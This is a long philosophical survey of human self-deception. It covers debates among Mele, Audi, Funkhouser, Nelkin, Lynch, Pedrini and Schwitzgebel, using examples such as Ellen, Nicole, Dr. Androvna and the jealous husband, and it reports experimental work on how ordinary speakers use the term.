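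Audi thinks this preserves what is right in the comparison with deceiving another person. The car dealer knows the engine is failing while his customer believes it is sound, and Ann knows she is dying while she avows that she will recover. Someone who merely holds a false belief lacks this division, even if a wish led to the belief. Audi imagines a man who wants to believe that mechanical failure caused a plane crash, so he looks for people who think it did. He happens to talk to Eva, who convinces him with a good argument that a bomb was the cause. Mechanical failure was the real cause, and the man's evidence, though complicated, favors it on balance. He would not have this false belief if he had not acted on his wish, but Audi thinks he is simply mistaken, not self-deceived.

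Mele can answer that the wish produced this belief by an abnormal route, much as rereading a message led Sid to the friend who was joking. Audi expects this answer and says that he could revise the case so that part of the man's own evidence does what Eva's argument did. His main point, which does not depend on the example, is that whether people are self-deceived depends more on their state than on how they got there. On his view, a perfect copy of Ann would be self-deceived from her first moment, although she had never avoided a doctor. Audi admits that this is controversial. Philosophers who distinguish self-deception from innocent error by its cause have to reject it.

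Van Leeuwen objects to all views that replace the belief that p with something weaker than belief. In his example, a businesswoman takes out a loan because she expects profits. If her confidence affected only what she said, she would not borrow the money. Lynch makes a similar point about PJ Howard, who took real risks on the assumption that his partner was innocent.

Tamar Gendler's proposal (2007) that self-deception is a form of pretense partly meets this objection, because it gives the substitute for belief more influence on conduct. As Van Leeuwen describes her view, people who imagine that p may feel and act much as if they believed it, but imagining does not aim at truth as believing does. A boy who pretends that the floor is a river will jump from chair to chair with real excitement, even though the carpet is dry.

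Pretense also makes the dynamic paradox easier to solve, because people can decide to pretend p but cannot simply decide to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person may be able to enter a state other than belief intentionally without paradox. But the boy knows that he is pretending, and if Ann knew that she was pretending, she would not be self-deceived. If she does not know, Gendler has to explain what hides it from her, just as Davidson had to explain what separates Carlos's two beliefs.

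Gendler supports her view with the case of a man diagnosed with a terminal illness. He denies that he is ill and argues that the diagnosis is wrong. When he gets the chance to take a drug that would cure the illness but harm anyone who did not have it, he takes it. Gendler infers that he really thought he was ill and had been pretending otherwise, to himself as well as to other people.

### Nicole's detour

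In *Do the self-deceived get what they want?*, Funkhouser (2005) argues that self-deceivers are moved by a desire to believe p but fail to satisfy it. Instead of believing p, they end up with a false second-order belief, which is a belief about one's own beliefs. Ellen, for example, would believe that she believes she is doing well.

Funkhouser's own example is Nicole, whose friends tell her that her husband, Tony, is having an affair with another woman. She has strong evidence that they are right. Funkhouser's explanation of her behavior goes as follows:

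1. Nicole laughs off her friends' concerns and thinks to herself that Tony is certainly faithful.
2. When she is driving and Tony might be at the other woman's house, she avoids going past it.
3. Her driving makes sense only if she believes that Tony is having the affair.
4. This belief cannot explain what she says and thinks about him, since she is not lying. Funkhouser explains her words by her belief that she believes Tony is faithful.
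5. Her second-order belief is false. She does not believe that Tony is faithful, and is wrong about her own mind.

Nicole believes that Tony is having an affair. She does not believe that he is faithful, but she believes that she does. Her two beliefs do not contradict each other, because "Tony is having an affair" and "I believe that Tony is faithful" could both be true. Funkhouser therefore concludes that all self-deception is a failure of self-knowledge.

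If Nicole really believed that Tony was faithful, she would drive past the house without a thought, and her words and conduct would agree. Funkhouser calls such a person self-deluded, and he would presumably say the same of Sid. Hubbs (2018) explains in *Self-Deceptive Resistance to Self-Knowledge* that the two conditions raise different problems. To understand self-delusion, we have to explain how someone came to misjudge the evidence, whereas understanding self-deception requires reconciling what a person says with what she does. Lynch adds that some philosophers reserve the word "delusion" for untroubled belief against the evidence, because someone who is not troubled at all by strong contrary evidence seems to have a disorder. Funkhouser gave up his strict distinction in 2009 and has since counted both conditions as self-deception.

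Jordi Fernández (2013) has a similar view, but he always counted both conditions as self-deception. According to Hubbs, he thinks self-deception has two remarkable features. We find the self-deceiver's condition objectionable, and her behavior conflicts with what she claims to believe. Nicole has both features, but someone like Sid has only the first, and Fernández finds him less interesting for that reason.

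It is not obvious how Nicole could form her second-order belief. People usually find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Asked whether she believes that Tony is faithful, Nicole would think about Tony, and if she believes that he is having an affair, she should answer no. Funkhouser can say that her desire to believe in Tony biases her view of her own mind, as Sid's desire biases his view of Roz. But then she must misjudge her own belief while it is guiding where she drives.

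Hubbs has a different objection. If a friend tells Nicole, "You only insist that he's faithful because you can't bear to think otherwise," she will probably dismiss this too. Hubbs thinks she is avoiding the fact that she has no good reason to think she believes Tony is faithful. Funkhouser explains her detour by saying that she believes the thing she is avoiding. If he explains her resistance to the friend in the same way, she must believe that her second-order belief, that she believes Tony is faithful, is unwarranted. But unless she knowingly holds an unwarranted belief, she also believes that it is warranted. She therefore has contradictory beliefs, which Funkhouser wanted to avoid.

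Funkhouser could reply that Nicole dismisses the remark because she thinks it is false, and that dismissing a remark is unlike taking a detour around a house. He could also say that she only suspects her friend is right. But if a suspicion can explain why she resists the remark, it may also explain the detour, in which case we don't have to say she believes there is an affair.

### Doubt and Dr. Androvna's will

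Mele answers the tension objection the same way he explained the husband who vouches for his wife but distrusts her: a person can believe p and still think there is a significant chance that not-p. Nicole could think it 70 percent likely that Tony is faithful and still not want to risk seeing his car outside the other woman's house. Lynch explains that such a doubt would also make her uncomfortable because she has a stake in the answer. People are uncertain about many other things without minding.

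Amélie Rorty's example of Dr. Androvna, a cancer specialist, is a harder test. Dr. Androvna denies that she is ill, but she is drawing up a detailed will. Audi could say that she knows she is dying. But writing a will takes little effort, and hers would matter a great deal to her if she were dying. Even if she thought it 70 percent likely that she was well, which Mele would count as believing it, she would still have good reason to write one.

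The same reasoning weakens Gendler's inference about the man who takes the drug. Suppose that he puts the value of a cure at 100 and the harm that the drug would do him if he were healthy at 20. If c is his confidence that he is ill, taking the drug is worthwhile when

100 × c > 20 × (1 − c)

which is true whenever c is greater than one in six. A man who was 80 percent confident of his health should therefore take it. His choice would show that he thought himself more likely to be ill than well only if the drug would harm a healthy person at least as much as it would help a sick one.

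Dr. Androvna's will on its own is consistent with both Audi's account and Mele's, so we would have to watch her make other decisions to learn more about her. Lynch describes a patient who is unsure whether she will survive, and who might both draw up a will and book a summer holiday. If Dr. Androvna booked a holiday, Audi would find it hard to explain, because a woman who knew she would be dead by summer would be wasting her money. If she closed her practice and refused all appointments after the spring, Mele would find it hard to explain, because a 30 percent risk would hardly justify doing that.

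Mele's reply raises a problem, however. Nicole thinks to herself that Tony is "certainly" faithful. If she consciously thinks there is a serious chance she is wrong, she is more honest with herself than Funkhouser's description suggests. If her doubt is unconscious, Mele must posit a hidden attitude after all, though a weaker one than the belief that not-p. The condition he added in 2012 covers only conscious doubt. His conditions allow for self-deceivers with unconscious doubts but do not explain how such doubts work.

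Doubt also seems too weak to explain Funkhouser's other example, a balding man who denies that he is bald. He combs his hair over the top, poses for photographs at a certain angle and refuses to let his wife ruffle his hair. To do this, he must know where his hair is missing. But he could know that and still believe that he was not bald, if he had changed what he meant by the word. Van Leeuwen reports a proposal by Christoph Michel and Albert Newen that people deceive themselves by redefining terms in this way. Someone who does badly on a history test may decide that an erudite person need not know much history. A person with brown eyes cannot come to believe in this way that their eyes are blue. "Bald" is more like "erudite", since nobody has fixed how much hair a man must lose before the word applies.

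### Escapism

Lynch accepts that nagging doubt is characteristic of self-deception, and he thinks a deflationary account that allows for partial conviction can explain it. But he thinks some examples in this debate involve people who know the truth. In these examples, which he calls deep-conflict cases, a person avows p but her conduct seems to justify ascribing to her the belief that not-p. He considers such people escapists rather than self-deceivers.

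Lynch takes the distinction between escapism and self-deception from an article by J. L. Longeway (1990). Longeway describes a serious kind of escapism in which people avoid thinking about what they know to be true, "as a defense against reality itself". They may distract themselves, keep away from people and places that remind them of the truth, deny it aloud or pretend to themselves that they do not believe it. A man who drinks every evening to avoid thinking about his debts is an escapist. If he came to believe, against all the evidence, that he would easily repay them next year, he would be self-deceived as well. Lynch thinks that the two often occur together in real life, which is one reason people confuse them.

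Lynch argues that using "self-deception" for both conditions would make the word ambiguous. If we heard that Jones was deceiving himself about his marriage, we would have to ask whether he does not believe the truth, or knows it and won't face it. Lynch also thinks that avoiding a known truth has little in common with deceiving another person, because the deceived person typically ends up with a false or unwarranted belief. This second argument does not quite apply to Nicole as Funkhouser describes her, because she has a false belief about what she believes.

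Lynch suspects that philosophers expect a self-deceiver to know the truth because people who deceive others usually know it. He cites T. S. Champlin's reply, which compares self-deception with teaching oneself. A teacher normally knows what she teaches beforehand, but no one thinks that a self-taught person must have known the subject before she learned it.

Lynch judges whether a person believes p by the risks she will take on the assumption that p is true. Eating food is better evidence that someone believes it is not poisonous than saying so. Nicole loses nothing by telling her friends that Tony is faithful, even if he isn't, so her words are poor evidence that she believes it. For the same reason, Lynch thinks Gendler's patient reveals more by taking the drug than by disputing the diagnosis.

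But a detour of a few minutes requires hardly more of Nicole than her words do, so by Lynch's own test it is weak evidence that she believes in the affair. We would learn more from a decision with more at stake, such as whether to put her savings into a business with Tony. Lynch grants that the right verdict depends on the details of the case, and that someone who takes some risks on the assumption that p may be self-deceived in his sense.

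Escapism also does not explain why Nicole seems sincere. If a friend asks the man with debts whether he owes money, he can truthfully say yes, whereas Nicole tells even herself that there is no affair. If Lynch says that she is pretending, he has to explain, as Gendler does, why she doesn't notice.

### What ordinary speakers call self-deception

Both sides in this debate have claimed to describe what people ordinarily mean by self-deception. Mele says his account covers "garden-variety" cases, and Audi wants to do justice to self-deception "as pre-theoretically understood". In 2010 Mele tested ordinary usage by asking people without philosophical training to classify cases. They tended to apply the term to people who acquire a false or unwarranted belief. Lynch calls this result suggestive but not conclusive, because participants might have answered differently if they had also considered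 deep-conflict cases. The result also leaves open whether they thought a self-deceiver must have the false belief.

In 2024, Isern-Mas and Hannikainen varied features of Mele's stories about Beth, Betty, Don and Sid. In their first experiment, 160 English speakers read all four stories. Versions of Beth's story differed in whether she knew "deep down" that her father preferred her brothers, whether she wanted to make herself believe that she was his favorite, and whether she came to believe it. Each participant read all four stories with the same combination of features and rated from 0 to 100 whether each was a case of self-deception.

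Ratings were 13.9 points higher when the person acquired the false belief, 7.7 points higher when she had known the truth beforehand, and 6.0 points higher when she intended to change her own belief. But the average was above 50 for every combination, even the one with none of these features. Participants therefore gave most weight to the false belief, which Audi thinks self-deception does not require, and some weight to knowing the truth, which Mele thinks it does not require.

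The figure for intention is hard to interpret. Even when a story said that the person did not want to make herself believe something, participants gave an average rating of 68 out of 100 for how much she wanted to. A second experiment, with 304 people, suggests a reason. It compared characters whose mistake came from a motive, from a bias unrelated to what they wanted, or from an accident such as missing photographs. Participants saw more intention in the characters with a motive. They also rated those characters' stories 10.5 points higher for self-deception than the stories about accidents, and 5.3 points higher than those about unmotivated bias.

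These averages could arise if some people share Audi's definition and others share Mele's. To check, Isern-Mas and Hannikainen asked 110 people to classify 48 cases each with a yes or no, and analyzed each person's answers separately. The answers of 49 people were best explained by their adding up several features, none of which was required, and those of 13 by their applying one strict definition. For the other 48 people, the difference was too small to favor either explanation. A second statistical test more strongly supported the idea that people add up features.

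The answers of ten participants fit a formula in which each feature adds to a score:

Score = 3.58 (false belief) + 2.33 (intention) + 2.13 (bias) + 1.47 (earlier true belief) − 5.70

The formula leaves out the number for any feature the case lacks, and the probability of a "yes" is e^score ÷ (1 + e^score). A character like Mele's Beth, with a bias and a false belief but no intention or earlier knowledge, scores 0.01, so these participants would be evenly divided about her. Someone closer to Audi's Ann, who has a bias and knows the truth but lacks the false belief, scores −2.10, or about an 11 percent chance of a "yes". A traditional self-deceiver, with all four features, would have a 98 percent chance.

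This result counts against Audi, but Beth's story is not a fair test of his view. In the version where she fails to acquire the false belief, she is not described as sincerely avowing it or avoiding reminders of the truth. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen also acknowledge that people might have given less weight to the final belief if asked whether Beth was deceiving herself, rather than whether her story was "a case of self-deception".

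Surveys like these can test whether ordinary usage supports a philosopher who appeals to it, and so far it does not fully support either Mele or Audi. But they cannot settle whether Nicole believes that Tony is faithful or only believes that she believes it. The experimenters told participants what Beth believed, whereas Nicole's friends have only her words and her driving to go on.

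## What the self-deceived want, 2002 to the present

Philosophers disagree about whether self-deception stems from a desire for p to be true, a desire to believe p, or a desire to avoid distress. Nicole presumably wants Tony to be faithful, but driving down a different street cannot make him so. The detour might help her go on believing that he is faithful, or it might only save her from an upsetting sight.

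These desires usually lead to the same behavior, so we have to imagine choices in which they would not. Suppose that Ellen half suspects she is doing badly in biology and receives three offers:

- free tutoring, on condition that she first reads all her marks
- a pill that would make her certain she is doing well, and make her forget taking it, but would not change her marks
- a pill that would let her read her marks without any dread

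| Offer | If she mainly wants to do well | If she mainly wants to believe she is doing well | If she mainly wants to avoid distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Certainty pill | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Calming pill | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |

The table is simplified, because a student who wants to avoid distress but thinks ahead might accept the tutoring to escape the worse distress of failing the course. And if Ellen had no doubts at all, she would refuse the tutoring because she saw no need for it. If she attends a review session that the teacher holds for the whole class but turns down the tutoring, she wants to do well, and the admission puts her off. Gendler's patient, who took the cure while denying that he was ill, behaved in much the same way.

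### The desire to believe

Dana Nelkin proposed in 2002 that the desire behind self-deception is the desire to believe p. Her *Responsibility and Self-Deception* (2012) restates the account, on which a person deceives herself about p when she believes p because her desire to believe it biases her treatment of the evidence, and the evidence available to her better supports not-p. The person may also believe not-p, but need not.

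Mele's conditions do not specify what the person must want, and Nelkin thinks they therefore count too many cases as self-deception. In one of her examples, Otis likes to have an answer to every question, and someone asks him whether the 1991 Atlanta Braves would have beaten the 1999 New York Yankees. Because he wants to have an opinion, he concentrates on some statistics, ignores others that might make him doubt, and decides the Braves would have won. In another example, a small child named Ben wants his parents to come home and, through some complicated defense mechanism, comes to believe against his evidence that his babysitter is not a nice person. Desires have biased both beliefs, but Nelkin thinks neither Otis nor Ben has deceived himself.

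Ordinary speakers may be less sure, since Isern-Mas and Hannikainen's participants saw almost as much self-deception in stories about unmotivated bias as in stories about motivated bias. But if Nelkin is right about Otis and Ben, a theory has to restrict which desires count. Mele's 1987 requirement that the person want p to be true excludes Otis and Ben, but it also excludes the jealous husband. Requiring a desire to believe p would include him, since a man can want to believe that his wife is unfaithful without wanting her to be.

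Nelkin also claims that her account explains why young children don't seem capable of self-deception, since wanting to believe something requires the ability to think about one's own mind. She claims it also helps explain why we blame self-deceivers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her argument, a person who realizes that she wants to believe a claim can take special care in judging it. If almost any desire could bias her by some roundabout route, she could hardly know what to guard against.

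Funkhouser also holds that self-deceivers want to believe p, and he argues from their avoidance behavior. If Nicole were interested only in the truth about Tony, she would not avoid evidence about him. Funkhouser concludes that she primarily wants to believe that Tony is faithful. On his view, self-deceivers may or may not also want p to be true, and in "apathetic" self-deception they don't care whether it is. His examples of apathetic self-deception are beliefs that people adopt under peer pressure.

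Nelkin and Funkhouser disagree about whether self-deceivers get what they want. Funkhouser thinks they fail and end up with a false second-order belief. Nelkin thinks they succeed, and gives the example of a mother who deceives herself into believing that her son will return. The mother swears that he will, leaves his bedroom undisturbed and keeps the house number lit at night. Nelkin says the mother's belief explains all of this. But a mother with only a faint hope might also leave the light on, since doing so takes little effort.

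### Wanting the world to be a certain way

Pedrini (2012), in *What Does the Self-Deceiver Want?*, agrees that self-deceivers want to believe p but argues that they want to believe it because they want p to be true. She contrasts them with people who care only about being in a certain state of mind. For example, someone might take a drug that made her believe for a while that she was a brilliant mathematician, just to find out what believing it was like, without any wish to be a mathematician.

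According to Pedrini, self-deceivers work hard on the question of whether p is true. She mentions friends in unhappy relationships who phone at night to explain why they are really happy, or to report new evidence that a certain man or woman does like them. Nicole also finds stories to explain away the reports of Tony's car outside the other woman's house. Pedrini thinks that this work distinguishes self-deception from wishful thinking, and that Nicole would not do it unless she wanted Tony to be faithful.

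But Nicole would have to do the same work if she wanted only the belief. She has no drug, and people cannot simply decide to believe something, so she can believe in Tony only by finding reasons to. Pedrini answers this objection by saying that people normally treat their beliefs as representing the world and do not manipulate them from outside, as the drug taker does. That is probably true of Nicole, but she could still be looking for reasons because she wants the belief.

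Pedrini's explanation of the detour is more convincing. Like Mele, she holds that Nicole need not know about the affair at the start. Nicole wants Tony to be faithful, and she avoids the house because she fears finding evidence that he is not. The drug taker has little to fear from the truth about her mathematical talent, because she doesn't care whether she has any. Nicole's fear suggests that she cares about Tony's fidelity as well as her own beliefs. Funkhouser could still be right about what makes her turn off before the house. Even if she wants to believe that Tony is faithful only because she wants him to be, the detour only helps her believe it.

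At the end of her article, Pedrini suggests that the deepest motive may be a fear of the psychological pain that certain states of affairs would cause. If that fear alone explained the detour, Nicole would be willing to drive past the house after taking something to calm her. If she mainly wanted to believe in Tony, she would still avoid the house, because she might see something there that would end her belief.

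### The jealous husband

Twisted cases such as the jealous husband's are the best evidence that self-deception is motivated by a desire to believe, because Funkhouser and Nelkin can attribute that desire to the husband as well as to Nicole.

It is harder to see why he would want such a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates Nelkin's view with a person who wants to believe that she has left the stove on, since holding the belief ensures that it will be false, presumably because she will go back and check. But then she wants the belief only because she does not want her house to burn down, which is a desire about the world, as Pedrini would expect.

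Pedrini says that anyone who holds that the self-deceived desire to believe something still has to explain why Nicole wants a belief she likes and the husband wants one he dislikes. Perhaps both think that a good marriage requires fidelity. Nicole is determined that hers will meet this ideal, while the husband has a paranoid conviction that many marriages do not, and he wants to test his own. He may also want to prove himself right to ease his anxiety. On this view they may share a desire to believe, but they differ importantly in their values, fears and convictions.

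Other theories explain the husband without any desire to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several:

- Pears thought that the belief keeps the husband vigilant, which helps him to get rid of rivals and preserve the marriage.
- Annette Barnes held in 1997 that such beliefs reduce anxiety. Someone anxious about fire believes that the stove is on, checks it and feels better.
- Mele explains the belief by the cost of error. The husband does not want to be made a fool of, so he has more to lose by wrongly trusting his wife than by wrongly suspecting her.

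Mele adds that the husband's jealousy may come from wanting to keep his wife. He cites the psychologists Don Sharpsteen and Lee Kirkpatrick, who suggest that the threat of separation triggers jealousy, which serves to maintain close relationships. If the husband wrongly trusted his wife, he might do nothing to protect the marriage from a rival.

Mele objected in 2009 that Nelkin's account is too narrow. He described two jealous husbands, Jack and John, who have very similar evidence and treat it with a similar bias. Each falsely believes that his wife is having an affair. Jack wants to believe it. John does not, but he wants to avoid falsely believing that his wife is innocent. Mele thinks that if Jack is self-deceived, John very plausibly is too.

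Nelkin replies that self-deception has blurry boundaries and that John is at best a borderline case. John's desire also concerns his own beliefs, so it is close to Jack's. The closer a desire is to a desire for the belief itself, she says, the more clearly the person is self-deceived.

This reply weakens her case. John is surely the more familiar kind of jealous husband, since many people fear being fooled and few would like to believe the worst. If he is only a borderline case, then so are many cases of twisted self-deception, which were supposed to be the best evidence for the desire to believe. Anna Elisabetta Galeotti also objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that wanting to believe p whatever the state of the world borders on incoherence. That seems too strong. The atheist who set out to believe in God because it was the best bet had an odd but understandable desire.

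The husband's desires may not cause his belief. In *Emotion and Desire in Self-Deception*, Mele leaves open the possibility that emotions sometimes bias people without any motivation. In that case, jealousy alone would make the husband notice every late night at the office and overlook the innocent explanations, and we could learn nothing from his belief about what self-deceivers want. In Galeotti's theory, emotion filters the evidence before the person thinks about it. People who feel unable to cope with a bad situation may discount the evidence that things are fine and believe what they fear.

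We could test these explanations by seeing how a husband reacts to a reliable detective's report that clears his wife. John should accept it, perhaps after some questions, because it removes the danger he was guarding against. Jack would look for faults in the detective. A man biased by jealousy might accept the report on a calm day and reject it the next time his wife was late.

### Desires that people deny

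People can also deceive themselves about what they want. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* describes Patten's 2003 example of a smoker who does not notice that he is afraid of quitting, and so infers that he smokes because he enjoys it. He avows a desire for the pleasure of smoking, but a desire to avoid quitting better explains his behavior. He can make this mistake even if everything he believes about tobacco and his health is true.

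The smoker goes wrong by explaining his own conduct much as an observer would, like the interpreter in Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's self-signalling model. His smoking alone does not show what he wants, because he could be smoking from enjoyment or from fear of quitting. We would learn more by offering him a free and painless way to quit. If only fear kept him smoking, he would accept, so a refusal would suggest that he enjoys it. We would learn less if he accepted, because he might enjoy smoking and still quit for his health.

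Krstić objects that this is only a mistake, the same objection he makes to Mele's account of Sid. That seems right if the smoker has never thought about quitting. But if he is ashamed of being afraid and prefers to think of himself as a man who enjoys his pleasures, his mistake has a motive, as Sid's does.

Conflicting desires are less puzzling than conflicting beliefs. A person can knowingly want a cigarette and want to stop smoking without any static paradox. He deceives himself only when he denies or misdescribes one of the desires.

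In *Practical Self-Deception* (2012), Funkhouser argues that people can also deceive themselves into new desires, emotions, values and ways of life. He describes a young man who is attracted to men but wants to desire women instead. The young man does not want to believe that he is gay, but only because he does not want to be gay. He directs most of his conscious thoughts about sex toward women, but his underlying desires change little, and he remains celibate. In another example, a boy who loves drawing learns from his father that the arts are impractical and unmanly. He grows up saying that they are a waste of time and tries to value business, but he still catches himself doodling, and art still moves him.

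Funkhouser offers five conditions that he thinks are close to necessary and jointly sufficient. They apply to any state or behavior X, including a belief or a desire:

1. The person has a motive to X.
2. She is in a state that directly conflicts with X.
3. She does not have adequate reason to X.
4. She uses deceptive strategies to bring X about, often by misusing her own reasoning.
5. She has some success.

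Self-deception often succeeds only partly, so that the self-deceiver "half-desires" something or is "half-happy". Pedrini objected that a young man who deceives himself about his sexuality must at least believe he is heterosexual, which would make belief central again. Funkhouser replied that such a belief is often a result of the process and not a means to it. His example is a woman who has lost her mother and her job and wants to be happy. She forces smiles, dwells on whatever is pleasant, and tells herself things are fine. She does this partly because she does not yet believe she is happy. If she becomes somewhat happier, her belief that she is happier will be true.

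But if that belief is true, it is unclear what she has deceived herself about. Many people cheer themselves up in bad times by thinking of pleasant things, and we would not usually call that self-deception. The woman seems self-deceived when she insists that she is fine and then, as Funkhouser describes, bursts into tears. The boy who loved drawing is a clearer example because his words and his reactions conflict throughout. We could learn more about what he values by giving him a ticket to an exhibition and assuring him that his father will never know.

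### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The motives so far concern the person's own life and mind, but self-deception can also affect other people. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that it evolved to help people deceive others. They develop Trivers's earlier proposal that a person who has deceived herself does not give herself away. They also claim that she avoids the mental effort of conscious lying and may be punished less if others discover the falsehood, and that people who think too well of themselves benefit socially from the confidence they display.

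To explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, von Hippel and Trivers appeal to separations within the mind, such as those between conscious and unconscious memories or between automatic and controlled processes. A car dealer might remember a car's engine trouble unconsciously while consciously remembering only the good test drives, so he could praise the car with conviction.

Other researchers have raised several objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia collects:

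- David Dunning and Neil Van Leeuwen say that there is little evidence for the theory. Some data even suggest that others find habitual self-deceivers less trustworthy.
- People are poor at detecting lies, so a liar may gain little by believing what he says.
- Ryan McKay and Drazen Prelec point out that simply not caring about the truth would work as well and would let the person keep accurate information.
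- Often the self-deceiver is the only person deceived, as with Ellen, whose teacher knows her grades.
- Funkhouser, like Mele, doubts that an unconscious memory of the truth would help, because it would produce telltale signs of its own.

People's poor record at spotting lies does not affect the claims about effort and punishment. McKay and Prelec's objection is more serious. A car dealer who has never asked whether the engine is sound has nothing to hide, needs little effort, and can plead ignorance if the car breaks down. He could also find out if he needed to drive the car himself. The theory has to explain why people would evolve to form false beliefs when indifference would be safer.

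Van Leeuwen concludes that the capacity for self-deception is a by-product of other features of the mind. Funkhouser agrees that the mechanisms did not evolve for self-deception but thinks that self-deception about some subjects is still adaptive. In articles from 2017 to 2025 he has argued that many beliefs, including those that define a group, work as signals, somewhat as animals' displays do, because they change how other people treat the believer. For example, a man who believes that his party's leader has never lied shows the other members that he is loyal, and they may trust him more for it. Funkhouser now thinks that much self-deception serves to manage the impression we make on others, which he contrasts with raising our self-esteem or improving our mood.

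This would make sense of apathetic self-deception, which Pedrini doubts is possible. She argues that a man who takes his opinions from his friends may regard his friends as authorities, and so care whether the opinions are true. She adds that he is not indifferent if he goes to some trouble to justify them. But suppose that he changes his opinions whenever he changes his friends, and defends each new set as earnestly as the last. He would seem to care about the truth, since he argues for his opinions, but to care more about belonging, since he gives them up when he changes friends.

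Other people can see only what he says and does, so the signaling theory also has to explain why he believes his opinions and doesn't just repeat them. Perhaps sincere believers are more convincing, but this answer faces the same objections about poor lie detection and indifference to the truth.

A signal can also have a function the person doesn't know about, so these theories don't necessarily describe anyone's desires. Self-deception might have evolved because it helped our ancestors impress their neighbors, even if Ellen has no wish to impress anyone. The presence of an audience might explain her cheerful talk about biology, but the email from her teacher frightens her even when she is alone.

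## In-between and indeterminate belief, 2001 to the present

Most of the disputes about Ellen and Nicole are over whether each woman believes what she says, on the assumption that she either does or does not. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argued in 2001 that a person can be in between believing a proposition and failing to believe it, and that learning more about her may not yield a yes-or-no answer. He thinks that self-deceivers are in this position.

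### Belief as a profile of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, starts from dispositions, which are tendencies described by "if" sentences. Salt is soluble because it will dissolve if put in water. Some character traits consist of many dispositions. A hot-tempered man gets angry at small provocations, cools off slowly after a fight and feels frustrated as soon as someone thwarts him. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster a stereotype, meaning only the set of properties we associate with a thing. Being hot-tempered consists in matching the stereotype, and there is no further fact about the man's temper to discover.

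He treats belief in the same way. Suppose that Joe believes there is beer in his fridge. The stereotype for this belief includes three kinds of dispositions:

- behavioral ones, such as saying that there is beer if someone asks, and going to the fridge when he wants one
- phenomenal ones, which concern conscious experience, such as feeling surprised if he opens the fridge and finds no beer
- cognitive ones, which concern further thinking, such as concluding that there is beer in the house

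To believe p is to match the stereotype for p closely enough and in the right respects. Some dispositions in the stereotype are more central than others, but no single one is necessary or sufficient. Anyone who has all of them believes p and anyone who has none does not, but many people have some and lack others.

People also fail to act on a disposition for reasons unrelated to what they believe. Out of stinginess, Joe may tell a thirsty guest that he has no beer. Because this deviation from the stereotype has an excuse, it does not count at all against saying that he believes there is beer in the fridge. Schwitzgebel thinks no strict rule can separate excused deviations from the others, but he says we look at how the person would act in other situations. After the guest leaves, Joe will go to the fridge expecting a beer. If he had understood the question and denied having beer with no wish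 to lie, we would expect him to be wrong in other situations too, and perhaps to go out and buy some. Some excuses are only partial. If Joe knows his fridge is full of Budweiser but does not think Budweiser is a type of beer, it is unclear whether he believes there is beer in the fridge.

### Ellen's profile

The table lists eight of Ellen's dispositions and marks whether each fits the belief that she is doing well in biology.

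| Circumstance | What Ellen would do or feel | Kind | Fits "I am doing well"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend asks about biology | Says she is doing well, and means it | Behavioral | Yes |
| She thinks about the course on a walk | Feels confident that she missed nothing | Phenomenal | Yes |
| She hears that half the class is failing | Concludes that other people are in trouble | Cognitive | Yes |
| She has to choose next term's courses | Signs up for advanced biology | Behavioral | Yes |
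| The teacher hands back a quiz | Leaves it unread | Behavioral | No |
| The teacher tries to catch her after class | Rushes off | Behavioral | No |
| The email about her performance arrives | Feels a flash of dread | Phenomenal | No |
| She glimpses a failing mark by accident | Feels sick, but not surprised | Phenomenal | No |

The original story includes what she says, the unread results, the rush from the classroom and the dread. The other four rows are additions that seem consistent with it.

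Ellen says she leaves the quiz unread because she knows she missed nothing, and a truly confident student might do the same. But this excuse does not explain why an email frightens her or why a failing mark would not surprise her. She deviates from the stereotype whenever something might reveal her grades, so we cannot attribute the deviations to one unusual situation.

Every row has a yes or no answer, but there is no rule for combining the answers. Counting them does not help, because the count depends on which of Ellen's dispositions we list. A row for a phone call from the teacher would give "no" a majority, and a row for what she tells her parents would make the numbers equal again. We could decide that some rows matter more than others, but which ones matter depends on why we are asking. If her roommate wants to know what Ellen will say at dinner about biology, it is fair to answer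 that Ellen believes she is doing well. The same answer would mislead a tutor who wants to know whether Ellen will be glad to see her marks.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes a computer that is nearly always stable but tends to crash after printing. He can call it stable if his son wants to play games on an airplane, but he should say it isn't if a friend wants to print her dissertation. To be careful, he can say when it crashes, and it would then be odd to ask whether it is really stable. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we know all of Ellen's dispositions, it is just as odd to ask what she really believes. Finding out whether she would accept tutoring, or whether Dr. Androvna would book a summer holiday, would tell us more about their dispositions. This might show that the woman fits one belief after all, or it might leave her as divided as before.

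Schwitzgebel's example is Geraldine, whose teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticizes a friend's parenting because his daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that Adam has any such problem. When Adam comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and suspicious, and she sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would sincerely take it back. Schwitzgebel calls her at most partially self-deceived, since she sometimes admits the truth without hesitation. He says we cannot accurately describe self-deceivers in general as believing either the unpleasant proposition or its opposite.

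He also denies that they believe both. To believe p, Ellen would have to be generally disposed to act and feel like someone who is doing well, and to believe not-p, like someone who is not. No one can fit both profiles well at once. This avoids the static paradox but keeps the conflict, by treating it as a conflict between dispositions. Ellen can be confident with friends and frightened by email without paradox, just as a computer can crash only after printing.

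However, a mixed profile is not enough to make someone self-deceived. Schwitzgebel mentions gradually forgetting an old phone number, which he could recall easily at first, then only with effort, and finally only with a prompt. He was in between knowing the number and having forgotten it, but he was not deceiving himself. Ellen, unlike him, has a motive. Schwitzgebel describes her state and leaves it to theories like Mele's or Nelkin's to explain how she got into it.

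### How the avowal can be honest

If Ellen does not quite believe that she is doing well, her saying so may look like a lie. Schwitzgebel avoids this result by separating belief from judgment, which is the event of considering a question and reaching a conclusion. Bach similarly separates believing from thinking.

Usually a judgment changes the profile so quickly that we do not notice the difference. If a colleague tells Schwitzgebel that John has replaced Georgia as head of the department, he will start taking his questions to John and putting forms in John's mailbox. But sometimes the rest of the profile does not change. The Stoics' arguments have persuaded Schwitzgebel's invented character Kaipeng that death is not bad. Kaipeng sincerely judges this whenever he thinks about it, but he still trembles on the battlefield.

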